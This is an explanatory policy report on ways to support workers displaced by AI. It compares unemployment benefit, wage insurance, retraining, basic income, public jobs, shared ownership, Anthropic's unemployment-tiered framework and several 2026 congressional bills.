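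The political support for this aid would be harder to repeat. In 2020 the cause of the job losses was obvious, few people blamed the unemployed, and most expected the need to be temporary. AI displacement could build up over several years, without a sudden crisis that forced Congress to act. Even in 2020, the $600 supplement expired at the end of July, when unemployment was still above 10 percent, and Congress did not agree on a smaller replacement until late December. By 2022, after most of the aid had ended, the supplemental poverty rate was back up to 12.4 percent. The government also borrowed most of the money for the aid, at very low interest rates.

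### What each policy would repair

| Policy | What it would repair | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit | Lost income in the first months | Lower pay in the next job |
| Wage insurance | Part of the pay cut in a new job | People who find no job |
| Retraining | Difficulty of changing occupation | A shortage of jobs |
| Basic income | Lost income, whatever the cause | Loss of work and bargaining power |
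| Public jobs | Lost income and lost work | Much of a professional's pay cut |
| Shared ownership | The shift of income to owners | Hardship in the next few years |
| Taxes on automation | The speed of layoffs, lost revenue | People already displaced |

Unemployment benefit is the easiest to expand because it already exists and workers don't have to prove that AI took their job. It normally replaces about half of a worker's wage, up to a cap, for up to 26 weeks. The cap matters for the well-paid people in the Citrini scenario. In California it was $450 a week in 2025, so someone who had earned $180,000 a year would have received 13 percent of their former pay. Paying benefits for longer can weaken the incentive to look for work, but Anthropic's framework cites evidence that this effect was small after 2008 and during the pandemic, when jobs were scarce.

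Until 2022, a federal programme for workers displaced by trade included wage insurance. For up to two years, it paid workers aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages, within limits. Dynan and colleagues cite research in which eligible workers returned to work faster and earned more in the short run. Results in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

### Trials of retraining

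Government training has a mixed record. In a federal trial that began in 2011, researchers randomly assigned more than 30,000 jobseekers to different levels of help. Advice and job-search support from staff raised earnings modestly, but access to training funds produced no measurable further gain over the next two and a half years.

Programmes that train people for particular local employers do better. Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of these programmes and found large, lasting increases in earnings. But the programmes screened applicants first and mainly moved low-paid workers into better-paid industries, so the results may not apply to accountants who would have to take a pay cut.

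Benjamin Hyman studied workers who had lost jobs to trade, a group closer to the people AI might displace. Their applications for federal help went, more or less by chance, to strict or lenient investigators, so he could compare similar people with and without help. Those who got retraining and extended benefits earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. Hyman suggests that further technological change had made their new skills less valuable. If AI makes skills obsolete faster, the gains could fade sooner.

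The value of retraining also depends on which jobs remain. Retraining would be very useful in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where employers badly need workers for jobs outside offices, but of little use if machines could do those jobs too.

### Trials of cash payments

A basic income would cover everyone, including people who have never had a job. Dynan and colleagues estimate that $15,000 a year for every American would cost more than $5 trillion, almost as much as all current federal spending other than defence and interest. That is about 16 percent of GDP, compared with 9 percent for compensating cognitive workers. The net cost would be lower, because many people would pay some or all of it back in higher taxes.

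In the largest US trial so far, which Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. The first results, published in 2024, showed that the larger payments reduced employment by about two percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. In the second year they worked about six days more than other unemployed people, though a change in benefit rules that year may explain part of the difference. They also reported better wellbeing.

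Based on these trials, modest payments are unlikely to cause large numbers of people to stop working. But the trials gave temporary payments to a few people in economies with plenty of jobs, so they cannot show how a society would cope if millions of people had no prospect of work, or whether taxpayers would keep funding the payments for decades.

### Jobs instead of cash

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to make up for lost jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in care, education and public services. When employers compete for workers, people can turn down bad offers and demand better pay. Cash would support people's spending but do less to preserve this bargaining power.

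Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans, 67 percent of whom thought a future in which most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad. Asked how people should then get an income, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 percent chose a universal payment. Some experimental evidence also suggests that work has value beyond the wage. In a camp for Rohingya refugees, paid work improved people's mental wellbeing more than cash alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to work temporarily without pay.

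Public jobs could cost less than a basic income. The extreme scenario adds about 14 million people to the unemployed. Employing them all at $50,000 each, including overheads, would cost $700 billion a year, or a little over 2 percent of today's GDP. The Works Progress Administration set a precedent in the 1930s, when it employed about 3 million people in a labour force of about 50 million. Much of its work was construction, which now needs more skill and equipment. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would suit such a programme better, because many families cannot afford it and some of the work requires little training. But some people who lose their jobs, such as former lawyers, may not be good at care work, and public jobs could draw workers away from private employers who needed them.

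### Shares for everyone

Governments could also buy shares in companies, through a public fund or individual accounts, so that everyone received some of the profits. Dynan and colleagues point out that a future government could cut a tax rate more easily than it could give away a public fund. Companies can also avoid taxes on profits, but they have less reason to avoid paying their own shareholders.

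The main problem with supporting people from an investment fund is the time it takes to build one. To pay each American $15,000 a year from a 4 percent return, the fund would need $375,000 per person, or a total of about $127 trillion, which is well over half of everything American households own. A fund started now could make only small payments by 2030. It would protect people better if they lost income slowly over several decades.

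### What economists and the public support

Karger and colleagues asked economists and the public about six policies. Among the economists, 71.8 percent supported retraining, 37.4 percent a basic income and 13.7 percent a job guarantee. More of the public supported the last two, with 47.9 percent in favour of a basic income and 57.1 percent in favour of a job guarantee.

Even retraining, the economists' favourite policy, would do little against severe displacement. They expected it to raise labour force participation in 2030 by one percentage point if AI progress was rapid, a scenario in which participation falls by 3.5 points. They also saw only a 10 percent chance that the government would adopt it. They expected a basic income to lower participation by two points, which is a serious drawback in a normal economy but matters less when there are too few jobs. Some of their preferences might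 therefore change in a crisis.

### Anthropic's plan and the bills in Congress

Anthropic's June 2026 framework matches policies to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it recommends investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training, and tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff. At about 10 percent, it recommends extending unemployment benefits automatically, and it would support rules that slow job displacement if they applied to every firm. If unemployment rises above any historical peak, it considers a basic income, public investment funds, and new taxes, including taxes on AI use.

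Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in when AI is taxed. Its framework discusses taxes on AI only in the most extreme case, and even then does not endorse a specific one, though Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share". Taxpayers, rather than AI companies, would mostly pay for the framework's early recommendations, although it suggests that shares in those companies could help to fund the accounts. The proposal to slow displacement goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, but it would apply only after unemployment had more than doubled.

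Members of Congress introduced several bills in the second half of 2026. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that many of them would create training programmes. Three others show the range of approaches:

- Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax AI tokens and, in the event of mass unemployment, spend the money on jobs in housing, infrastructure and care, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
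- A federal trust fund for workers and jobseekers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI, is the core of the bill in Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).
- Senator Ron Wyden's bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefit and make it last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

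All three sponsors are Democrats, and their bills were still proposals in late October. To become law, each would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The parties are cooperating to some extent on measuring the problem. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a joint effort by a Republican and a Democratic senator.

An automatic trigger like Wyden's would avoid the delay that followed the end of the $600 supplement, because Congress would not have to agree to extend benefits during a crisis. But 8.5 percent is a high threshold. Unemployment never gets near it in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, and people who give up looking for work are not counted as unemployed. For some policies, Dynan and colleagues suggest a trigger based on the share of income going to capital, which could respond to AI's effects even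 if unemployment stayed low.
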